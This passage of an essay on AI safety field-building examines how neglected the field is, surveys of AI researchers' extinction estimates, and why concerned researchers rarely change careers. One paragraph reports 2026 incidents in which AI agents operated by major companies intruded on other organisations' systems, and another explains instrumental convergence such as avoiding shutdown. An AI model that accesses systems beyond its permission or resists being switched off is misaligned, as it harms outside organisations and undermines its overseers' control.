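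Cotton-Barratt gets a similar formula, α/z, from the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases, with α determining how thick the tail is. Both formulas divide by the effort already spent, which answers the worry about the final piece. A newcomer will almost certainly not make the difference, but the chance is greater in a field where people have done less work, and the gain if it happens is the whole solution.

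Both versions assume that the problem has a solution, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some problems will turn out to be impossible. Anyone who still thinks there is a 50% chance that no amount of work would align a very capable system should halve the figures. The formulas also fail if part of the task is long and predictable. For example, if a solution needs an insight plus at least 1,000 years of routine work, researchers can't finish it in the first few hundred years, however lucky they are.

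### Is AI safety still neglected?

AI safety is less neglected by headcount than it was in 2022. 80,000 Hours gives a problem 8 points for neglectedness if about 100 people work on it full-time, 6 points for 1,000 and 4 for 10,000. On this scale, AI safety lost almost a point between 2022 and 2025, when McAleese's count rose from about 400 to 1,100. By the k/R formula, one more person in 2025 added only 36% as much as one more person in 2022.

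That assumes k stayed the same, but it may have risen. A commenter on *PSA* argued that incremental alignment work naturally looks more exciting as AI improves, because the problems of real systems become more like the long-term problems that worry researchers. Having better models to experiment on could offset some of the crowding.

Others compare the resources going to AI safety with those going to the rest of AI. In an essay published on For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner compared the number of people working on each. Hilton compared spending, with about $50 million going to reducing the worst risks in 2020 and between $1 billion and $340 billion to advancing AI. He wrote that even the lowest figure was about 100 times the safety spending, but by his own figures it was 20 times.

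The size of AI research appears nowhere in k/R, so ratios like these matter only to the extent that capabilities research makes the safety problem harder or brings the deadline closer. I think it does both, but we can't work out by how much from a ratio of 160 to one.

The most relevant comparison is between the number of people working on alignment and the amount of work needed, but it is also the hardest to make. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step with each new model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, still fears that there is too little time. A thousand people might be a respectable number if Leike is right, but even ten thousand might not be enough if Yudkowsky is.

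In *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, a June 2023 discussion of AI safety (AIS), Jackson Wagner suggested a benchmark something like the campaign against climate change, with governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps tens of thousands of people working just on strategy and laws. AI safety is nowhere near that. Some replies included the chance of success in the definition of "neglectedness", but another participant objected and wanted the word to refer only to the resources spent. That usage is better because people can spend any amount of money on a hopeless problem.

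A donor or job seeker only needs to know whether some other problem now offers more. If returns are logarithmic, the best allocation gives each problem resources in proportion to its k, weighted by importance. A commenter in *Is AI safety still neglected?* gave a simpler version of this rule: if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as preventing biological catastrophes, it should get ten times the resources.

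In the 2023 discussion, another commenter applied this to spending, estimating that roughly $1 billion a year, adjusted for quality, went to the worst biological risks and about $300 million went to AI safety in 2022. For someone who thinks AI safety is ten times as important and tractable as work on those biological risks, an extra dollar would do equal good in either field once AI safety received $10 billion a year. If they think it is a hundred times as important and tractable, the figure is $100 billion. The commenter called the estimate rushed, and it assumes that biological spending stays constant. But it shows why people who know the same headcount can disagree about whether the field is neglected, since they may disagree about how large and tractable the danger is.

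Some people who accept the danger now think the neglected work lies outside technical research. MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), wants effective altruists to expand well beyond traditional AI safety, into areas such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. Its author, who runs a think tank that does this kind of work, advises readers to discount the argument accordingly.

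Wagner thought that when people call AI safety "no longer neglected", they may only mean that it isn't automatically the best choice for someone with a big comparative advantage in another field. I think they are right in that sense. A field of 1,100 people still has plenty of room for one more, but a talented epidemiologist should consider what they would be giving up before they retrain.

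## How many AI researchers think the danger is serious

Surveys give some idea of whether AI researchers outside alignment reject the danger or accept it and work on something else. In the largest survey to ask about it, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In another survey, only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. People tend to quote whichever figure suits their argument, but both could be right, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

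### At least a 10% chance

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. They published the survey in a journal two years later, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey that asked AI researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but nearly half of that group still gave the worst outcome at least 5%.

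Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions. Of those asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share was 51% for a second version, which specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI systems, and 41% for a third.

People don't seem to hold these estimates very firmly. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Separate groups of 661 and 1,321 people answered the two questions, so the four-point gap could be chance, but the narrower question should still have produced lower estimates, and it didn't. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from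 AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

Critics have attacked the survey's wording. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that some questions assume machines that can do every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. This is a good objection to the 38% figure, but the direct questions didn't require that assumption and produced higher shares. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complains that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. The version of the question about losing control came closest to saying how, and it produced the highest share.

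Worried researchers may also have been more willing to reply. At the extreme, if nobody who ignored the survey would have given 10%, the true share would be about 6% (0.38 × 0.15) instead of 38%. This is very unlikely, because Grace and colleagues paid people to take part, gave few clues about the content beforehand, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

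In the survey, 70% of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. Since at most 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, about a fifth of respondents or more must have wanted extra safety research without thinking extinction that likely. The survey defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so some of them may have had in mind other risks, such as biased hiring software.

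The survey also asked about alignment, summarising an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI system could follow a request literally and still not do what people want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

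### The one thing that worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argued that surveys asking researchers for probabilities hide the uncertainty and variety of their views. They also pointed out that an organisation concerned with existential risk had run the 2023 survey. In June and July 2024, their own team at University College London invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part in a survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses and reported a response rate of 7.6%.

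The survey team asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account of the survey, calls this a clear corrective to media hype.

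It is a weaker corrective than it sounds, because no worry appeared in even 11% of answers. The categories also split up people with similar fears. Another 4.0% of answers mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0% mentioned human disempowerment. Combined with the 3.4%, these make up at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could fall into several categories. Even together, they would rank behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation.

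### How both results can be true

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century and a 95% chance that fake videos swing an election within five years. If a survey asked her for the probability of extinction, she would be among the 38% to 51%, but if it asked what worries her most, she would say fake videos and be among the 97% who didn't name existential risk.

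She hasn't contradicted herself. Few people decide what to worry about by multiplying probability by deaths, which would rank extinction far higher. A harm that is close and almost certain can easily feel more pressing than a much larger one that probably won't happen.

Suppose 1,000 researchers answered both surveys in the same proportions as the real samples. At least 380 would give a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome, and 34 would name existential risk as their main worry. Even if all 34 were among the 380, the other 346 (91%) would have named something else. With the broader count of 84 instead of 34, that number falls to 296 (78%). So most researchers who think the danger is substantial probably worry more about something else.

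### Newer surveys

Both surveys are more than two years old. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

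The panel was judging a much smaller disaster than extinction, so this result is less alarming than it looks beside a 5% chance of extinction. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The result shows that experts expect serious trouble soon, but not how many of them fear extinction.

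Opinion about the speed of AI development may have shifted more. In the 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Researchers can also want a slowdown for other reasons, such as job losses or cyberattacks.

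The American public holds similar views. In five national polls, between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

### Whose estimate it is

The most frequently quoted estimates come from individuals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 20% probability of catastrophe from Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited living scientists, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Company staff have also issued warnings. 1,171 employees signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and an Anthropic researcher gave an estimate of more than 10% in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. But famous researchers disagree widely. The computer scientist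 Roman Yampolskiy has said 99%, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has said less than 1%.

Group estimates also vary with how the group was formed. The table includes results from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
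| 88 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| 1,321 authors of AI papers | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience of a public event at Harvard | Almost the same question as the authors of AI papers | 40–60% | 50.5% |

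The highest estimates come from people who chose to attend an event about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives self-selection as one likely reason for the Harvard result, along with small changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

The 59 people in the fourth row attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. They answered in February 2026 and agreed to let the organisers publish their responses. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

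Even in this worried group, only 15% chose technical AI safety research when asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth out of 14, while advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy came top. Respondents also leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power.

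Attendees broadly agreed in their memos for the summit that AI safety was limited by a lack of talent rather than a lack of funding. Given the survey answers, many probably meant people who can influence governments or run organisations, as well as alignment researchers.

One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one set of views, which the commenter thought represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended memos about human takeover before the survey. One organiser accepted that the memos had some effect but thought it was small, because many attendees had considered these questions long before and many had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The survey is good evidence of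 what one influential part of the field wants, but it provides almost no evidence about AI researchers in general.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether researchers are relaxed about the danger because nobody has explained it to them. He surveyed 111 people, about 10% of those he contacted. Two thirds were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of the latter from the fellowship that funded the survey. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

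Many of these experts knew little about alignment research. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew more tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

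Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23²).

Even that correlation between familiarity with the terminology and agreement that the risks are overstated could be mostly due to the few safety researchers in the sample. Their average agreement was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics, and they knew the terminology from their work. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, the difference between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated within each group.

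Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger sample. People who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. This could be because thinking about the danger makes people worry, or because worried people think about it more.

Field's survey included an experiment that could help tell these explanations apart. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings: a passage by Russell about alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's later essay *Situational Awareness*, or a magazine article that avoided AGI and extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued to the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and the readings took less than five minutes. The experiment suggests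 that a short reading is unlikely to have a large, immediate effect, but a month of serious study might still change many minds.

For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), Trötzmüller interviewed 22 effective altruists who doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or thought their movement overrated AI safety. Of these, 40% had already spent at least 100 hours reading, thinking or talking about the subject.

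Researchers' concern also depends on whether they expect AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Learning alignment vocabulary wouldn't change the mind of someone who thinks the systems it describes will never exist. Better explanations would probably persuade some researchers, but much of the link between knowledge and concern probably comes from worried people seeking out the arguments.

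### What sceptics said in 2022

Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in 2022, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews. The common ones were that AGI is too far away to worry about, that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that safety work slows useful progress. When Field put these statements to his own respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

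Trötzmüller's interviewees gave many of the same reasons. Several expected slow progress because earlier predictions had failed, or because they thought machine learning lacked something essential to intelligence. One couldn't imagine a company letting an AI system carry out its own solution before a person had evaluated it. Another wanted concrete examples of AI going wrong instead of "big arguments".

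These objections date from before ChatGPT, and some are now less convincing. Hendrix describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. These are examples of AI going wrong, though nowhere near an existential catastrophe, and they show that companies let AI systems act without a person approving every step. They don't answer the objection that one AI system, however intelligent, could never overpower all of humanity.

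Other interviewees objected to how much attention AI safety received rather than to the idea of danger. One thought the field already had enough excellent people. Another said effective altruists were pushing more people towards AI safety than it had jobs for, including people who would do better elsewhere, and that those who failed to find a job might feel guilty. Someone can hold these views and still think the risk is high. More jobs might bring such people into the field, but persuading them that AI is dangerous would not.

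### How many people the field loses at this step

How much of the shortage comes from disbelief depends on how likely a person must think catastrophe is before they would consider the work. If a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome is enough, 38% to 51% of researchers already qualify, or 38,000 to 51,000 of Aschenbrenner's 100,000. McAleese's 620 technical safety researchers are only 1.2% to 1.6% of that number. If all the other researchers became equally worried and joined at the same rate, the field would grow to between 1,200 and 1,600 people. Disbelief would therefore explain a factor of two or two and a half in the 160-to-one ratio of AI researchers to safety researchers, and nearly all the shortage would come from worried researchers not joining the field.

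But perhaps people change careers only for the problem that worries them most. For 3.4% to 8.4% of researchers, or 3,400 to 8,400 people, that problem is existential risk or alignment. The 620 are between 7% and 18% of this group. Most of the drop-off would then happen at this first step. On the loosest count of the field, about 3,900 people, a large share of the group might already be working on safety.

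The figure of 100,000 researchers is a guess, and if there are fewer, the later losses are smaller. But the share who believe in the danger doesn't depend on that guess, and it is too high for disbelief alone to explain why so few people work on alignment. Tens of thousands of researchers probably think AI has at least a one in ten chance of ending or permanently crippling humanity, and most of them work on something else.

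## Why people who accept the danger do not change careers

In 2022 Vael Gates asked some of the AI researchers in the interviews described above whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of these first wanted to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. About three quarters of those who answered showed no interest, even though Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments.

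Five or six months later, 15% of interviewees told Gates that the conversation had led them to do something new at work. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates's own analysis, reports that none of these people had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. The group was only about a dozen people, but the result suggests that asking researchers whether they would switch is a poor way to find out who will.

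Nobody seems to have followed a large group of researchers who accept the danger to see who changes jobs and why. The explanations below rest on theory, experiments and studies in other fields, and small surveys of people who were already trying to get into AI safety.

### One person pays and everyone benefits

Aligned AI would be a public good, meaning that people would benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. If alignment researchers prevent a catastrophe, an engineer who stayed in online advertising also survives.

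The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to provide public goods even when every member wants them. Suppose one more career in alignment lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million and costs the person $100,000 in lost earnings (both numbers are invented). With eight billion people alive, that career saves 800 lives in expectation. But the person's own chance of survival rises by only one in ten million, which is worth $1 to someone who values their life at $10 million. Someone who cared only about themselves would not switch careers, because they would lose $100,000 for a benefit worth $1. Olson thought large groups overcome this problem only by forcing members to contribute or by giving contributors a private reward.

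The argument is weaker for anyone who cares about other people. At the same $10 million per life, 800 lives are worth $8 billion, so a person should switch if they value a stranger's life at one eighty-thousandth of their own. Most people care more than that, or say they do. They are also less selfish than the theory assumes. In a 1995 review of laboratory experiments, John Ledyard found that players typically began by giving 40% to 60% of their money to a shared pot that paid everyone, though they gave less as the game went on. But the stakes were small, and it is harder to be generous with a career than with a few dollars.

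So selfishness can't be the whole explanation. To stay in their current career, a mildly altruistic person would also have to think that their own work on alignment would reduce the risk by much less than one in ten million, or not at all. Many researchers may well think this, and they may be right about their own work.

The evidence from AI companies is anecdotal. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He had worked there for four months and gave up the equity he would have started to receive after six, but he kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably received their shares. Coxon's resignation also got more publicity than most career changes do. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives*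 (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. A researcher who quietly moves to an alignment team makes a similar kind of sacrifice without that publicity.

People can also hurt their careers by raising concerns in the jobs they already have. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on interviews with technology company staff who were trying to get their employers to take AI ethics seriously. One said that being loud about putting on the brakes "was a risky thing to do". Another, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left after realising that he had no protection. Their concerns were mostly not about extinction, but people who worry about extinction face the same incentive. Someone who asks for a launch to be delayed misses a promotion, while the benefits of the delay are spread across the whole company or the whole public.

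### Waiting for someone else

In Olson's argument, people hold back because each contribution is too small to be worth making. They may also hold back when a single contribution would be enough, because each hopes somebody else will make it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. The usual example is a neighbourhood power cut that one phone call would fix, where everyone would rather a neighbour made the call.

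Suppose N people each gain b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts pays c, which is less than b. Call q the chance that any given person does nothing. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who waits gets b unless all the other N − 1 people wait too, so they expect b(1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium people must be indifferent between the two, since otherwise everyone would do the same thing:

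b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody acts is q multiplied by itself N times:

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table gives the results when acting costs a tenth of what each person stands to gain (c/b = 0.1).

| Number of people | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts | Expected number who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
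| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.0023% | 10% | 2.3 |

Adding people makes it more likely that nobody acts, though the chance never rises above 10%. The number of volunteers, shown in the last column, matters more for alignment. It barely rises between ten people and 100,000, because each person's chance of acting falls almost as fast as the group grows. A research field needs more than two or three volunteers, though that many would be plenty for a phone call.

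Alignment also differs from the phone call in that no single person can supply the whole benefit, so b far overstates what one volunteer achieves. If the work needed at least 1,000 people and fewer would accomplish nothing, joining would be pointless unless about 999 others joined, and an empty field could stay empty even if everyone were willing to be the thousandth. Another difference is that people can see roughly how many others have already volunteered. This can work against the field, because someone who believes that the AI companies have the problem well staffed has a reason to do something else. Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay was an attempt to correct that belief.

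Psychologists have a related idea, diffusion of responsibility, which doesn't require anyone to calculate. People feel less obliged to help when they know that others could. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in 1968 with New York students who sat alone in separate rooms and thought they were discussing college life over an intercom. Another participant, actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others.

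If five people each have a 31% chance of helping a seizure victim and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is 84% (1 − 0.69⁵), almost the same as for one person alone. So the victim is about as safe with a crowd, contrary to the usual interpretation, even though a smaller share of people act. That smaller share matters for alignment, which needs many people, while a seizure victim needs only one.

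Bystanders have mostly been more helpful in field studies. When Irving Piliavin and colleagues staged collapses on the New York subway in the late 1960s, passengers helped a man with a cane without prompting in 62 of 65 trials, and larger groups were no slower to help. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about 91% of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues did find that people help less when others are around, but this effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

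The risk from AI is neither immediate nor obvious, unlike a street fight, where all the bystanders can see the fight and know that the others see it too. It is closer to the ambiguous situations in which people look to others before deciding whether anything is wrong. There is no experiment on diffusion of responsibility in career choice, let alone in alignment. The closest evidence comes from researchers who told Gates they didn't want to work on alignment. Some felt that it wasn't their problem to address, and others expected people to solve it in the normal course of developing AI.

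### The price of a new research topic

A researcher who wants to help still has to stop doing something they are good at. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) gives a decent estimate of how much this matters in medicine. It studied competitions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that set aside money for research on a particular topic, such as childhood brain tumours. Most NIH grants let scientists choose their own topic, but to compete for this money they may have to switch to a new one.

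Myers compared how much money each competition offered, how similar its topic was to each scientist's earlier publications, and whether the scientist applied. An algorithm measured similarity from the text, giving two documents a high score if they shared topics that few other documents mention. He used the scientists' choices to work out how much extra money it took to make up for a less familiar topic.

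It took a lot of funding to get scientists to change their research. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's research, a common size of change in his data, took roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than any of the common NIH grants provide. A change of one standard deviation required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to an early version of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

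One standard deviation is a small distance between research projects. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and one about a standard deviation further away would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. Most outsiders would struggle to see these as different fields, yet the average scientist would want a fourfold increase in funding to pick the less familiar project.

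In the raw data, familiarity also had a much larger effect than money. A competition in the top 1% for similarity to a scientist's past work attracted that scientist roughly 100 times as strongly as one at the 80th percentile, according to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the AEA, which published the study.

The moves didn't last either. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning a grant differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. Winners published more, and their work was closer to the topic NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four or five years.

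The $4 million figure doesn't transfer directly to alignment. It is grant money for staff and equipment, not personal income. Biomedical scientists also have more to abandon, since one piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000, while someone who trains language models can use the same chips and much of the same code to study deception in those models. The scientists in the study were also established enough to compete for large grants, and a second-year doctoral student has less invested in a topic. These differences suggest that it would take less money to get AI researchers to switch. But Myers measured moves within medicine, and a computer vision researcher who takes up alignment may be making a much bigger change than a scientist who moves from one vaccine to another.

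Gates's interviews support the same conclusion as Myers's data. When Gates raised the idea of alignment research, people wanted to know which directions were close to their present interests and skills. Gates concluded that it works better to offer researchers concrete problems they can add to their existing work than to present general philosophical ideas or ask for a complete change of direction. I think this is the most useful practical lesson in the evidence on career changes, although the work closest to what people already do may not be the work alignment most needs.

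### Credit and taste

Scientists also choose problems for the recognition that a solution would bring, and in the best-known model this motive helps neglected fields. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide itself between a promising method and a less promising one. It is usually best for some people to try the less promising method, in case the favourite fails. Wanting credit gives scientists a reason to spread out, because each has a smaller chance of being the one who succeeds if the method is crowded. If they cared only about the truth, they might all choose the favourite.

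Suppose 100 researchers each choose between method A, which has an 80% chance of success, and method B, which has a 20% chance, no matter how many people work on either. If a method succeeds, one of the people using it, picked at random, gets the credit. Once 80 people use A and 20 use B, each has a 1% chance of getting credit, so nobody gains by switching. By this logic, the chance of credit should draw people into alignment because so few work on it.

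The result depends on the two prizes being equally large. If success with B brought only a tenth as much credit, B would attract two people instead of 20. Success in alignment may likewise have brought less credit. A researcher who prevents a disaster has no evidence of it to show, unlike one who raises a model's score in mathematics. Reviewers and hiring committees also reward the kinds of result they know how to judge.

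Nobody has measured whether alignment work earns less credit, or how much less. Myers remarks that science's emphasis on priority and prestige may lead scientists to prefer different work from what society wants, but his study doesn't test this. Some signs suggest that any handicap has shrunk. The main machine learning conferences now accept far more safety papers than in 2019, so researchers can build an ordinary academic record on the subject. Even in 2022, Gates found that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments about AI risk, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. This could be a fluke, because Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, but it isn't what we would expect if worrying about AI were embarrassing at the top of the field.

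Taste may also keep people out of alignment research, though its effect is harder to study than that of credit. Some people became computer scientists because they like making things work, and they may find it dull to spend a month working out why a test failed to detect a model's hidden goal. They may be right to stay away, since people tend to do poor research on questions that bore them.

### Fit, family and strain

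Many people who accept the danger doubt that they are the right people to deal with it. Gates's uninterested interviewees often said that their skills or position suited them to something else, or that they weren't at the forefront of the relevant research. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which covers the same interviews, adds that some felt unqualified. It is hard to tell from these answers how many people were underestimating themselves, how many were right, and how many were giving a polite excuse.

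The same analysis includes a survey from early 2021 by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. Academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships, and more concerned about funding. One of the people who ran the survey later recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they hadn't heard of. If that range is right, better information would have been an easy way to remove some of the obstacles, at least in 2021.

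Location and money also matter. In a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to, the biggest obstacle was the lack of local, well-paid jobs, which scored 3.11 on a scale from 0 (not at all limiting) to 5 (extremely limiting). Lack of mentorship came next at 3.03. Financial limits on a career change scored 2.92 among people interested in governance but only 1.90 among technical people. Both countries are far from the main AI companies, so people in San Francisco or London would probably rate the lack of local jobs as much less limiting.

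*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 professionals who were trying to move into the field. They had about 15 years' experience on average, in areas such as law, policy, health care and technology, and 13 described the move as the most complicated career change they had ever made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences, and one had built evaluation tools without pay at night and at weekends. In-person work trials lasting several days were difficult for people who needed a visa or couldn't get away from other commitments.

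However, all these people had decided to try changing careers, so the interviews would have missed anyone who looked at their mortgage, talked to their partner and stayed in their job. The interviews show how large the sacrifices can be but not how many people they deter, and few of the interviewees were AI researchers.

Another possible deterrent is that alignment researchers may never learn whether their work helped. A capabilities researcher can run a benchmark the same day, but experts disagree about whether alignment methods tested on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Only anecdotal evidence links this uncertainty to career decisions. The Australian and New Zealand survey covered a different problem, a lack of good feedback on people's AI safety work, which technical respondents rated 2.50, about halfway up the scale.

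In the same survey, 26 of 36 people who answered had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career, and 83% of respondents had at least sometimes felt emotions such as self-doubt or fear of failure. Successif, which has advised more than 200 mid-career and senior professionals, also describes negative emotions as common among people moving into work on AI risk. Neither source has a comparison group, and many doctoral students and job seekers in other fields would probably give similar answers. Loneliness during a career change also can't have deterred people who never tried to switch, unless a friend warned them about it.

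Finally, some people accept that AI is dangerous but think something else deserves their time more. In Gates's interviews, 17 of the 97 researchers were more concerned about people misusing AI than about misalignment, and 11 thought AI posed less danger than other large-scale risks. Most researchers who give extinction a substantial chance probably worry more about something else, as the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues suggests. Working on that instead is consistent with their beliefs.

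### Do they really believe it?

A harsher explanation is that people who say AI might kill everyone, but carry on as before, don't believe it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this charge mainly against the people who run and staff AI companies. It contrasts engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will suffer a serious structural failure in 50 years, with AI executives, who calmly discuss a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. It calls this absence of grief or horror a "missing mood", a phrase borrowed from the economist Bryan Caplan. What people expect to happen can differ from both what they say in public and what they tell themselves.

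The supplement also discusses a more cynical explanation, close to Olson's. An engineer may think that everyone will probably die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the money and the interesting company. The supplement gives this some weight but treats it as overstated, and gives more weight to optimism and to people getting used to risk. It presents these explanations as guesswork based on experience, including conversations with many of the people concerned, and has no data on what they privately expect.

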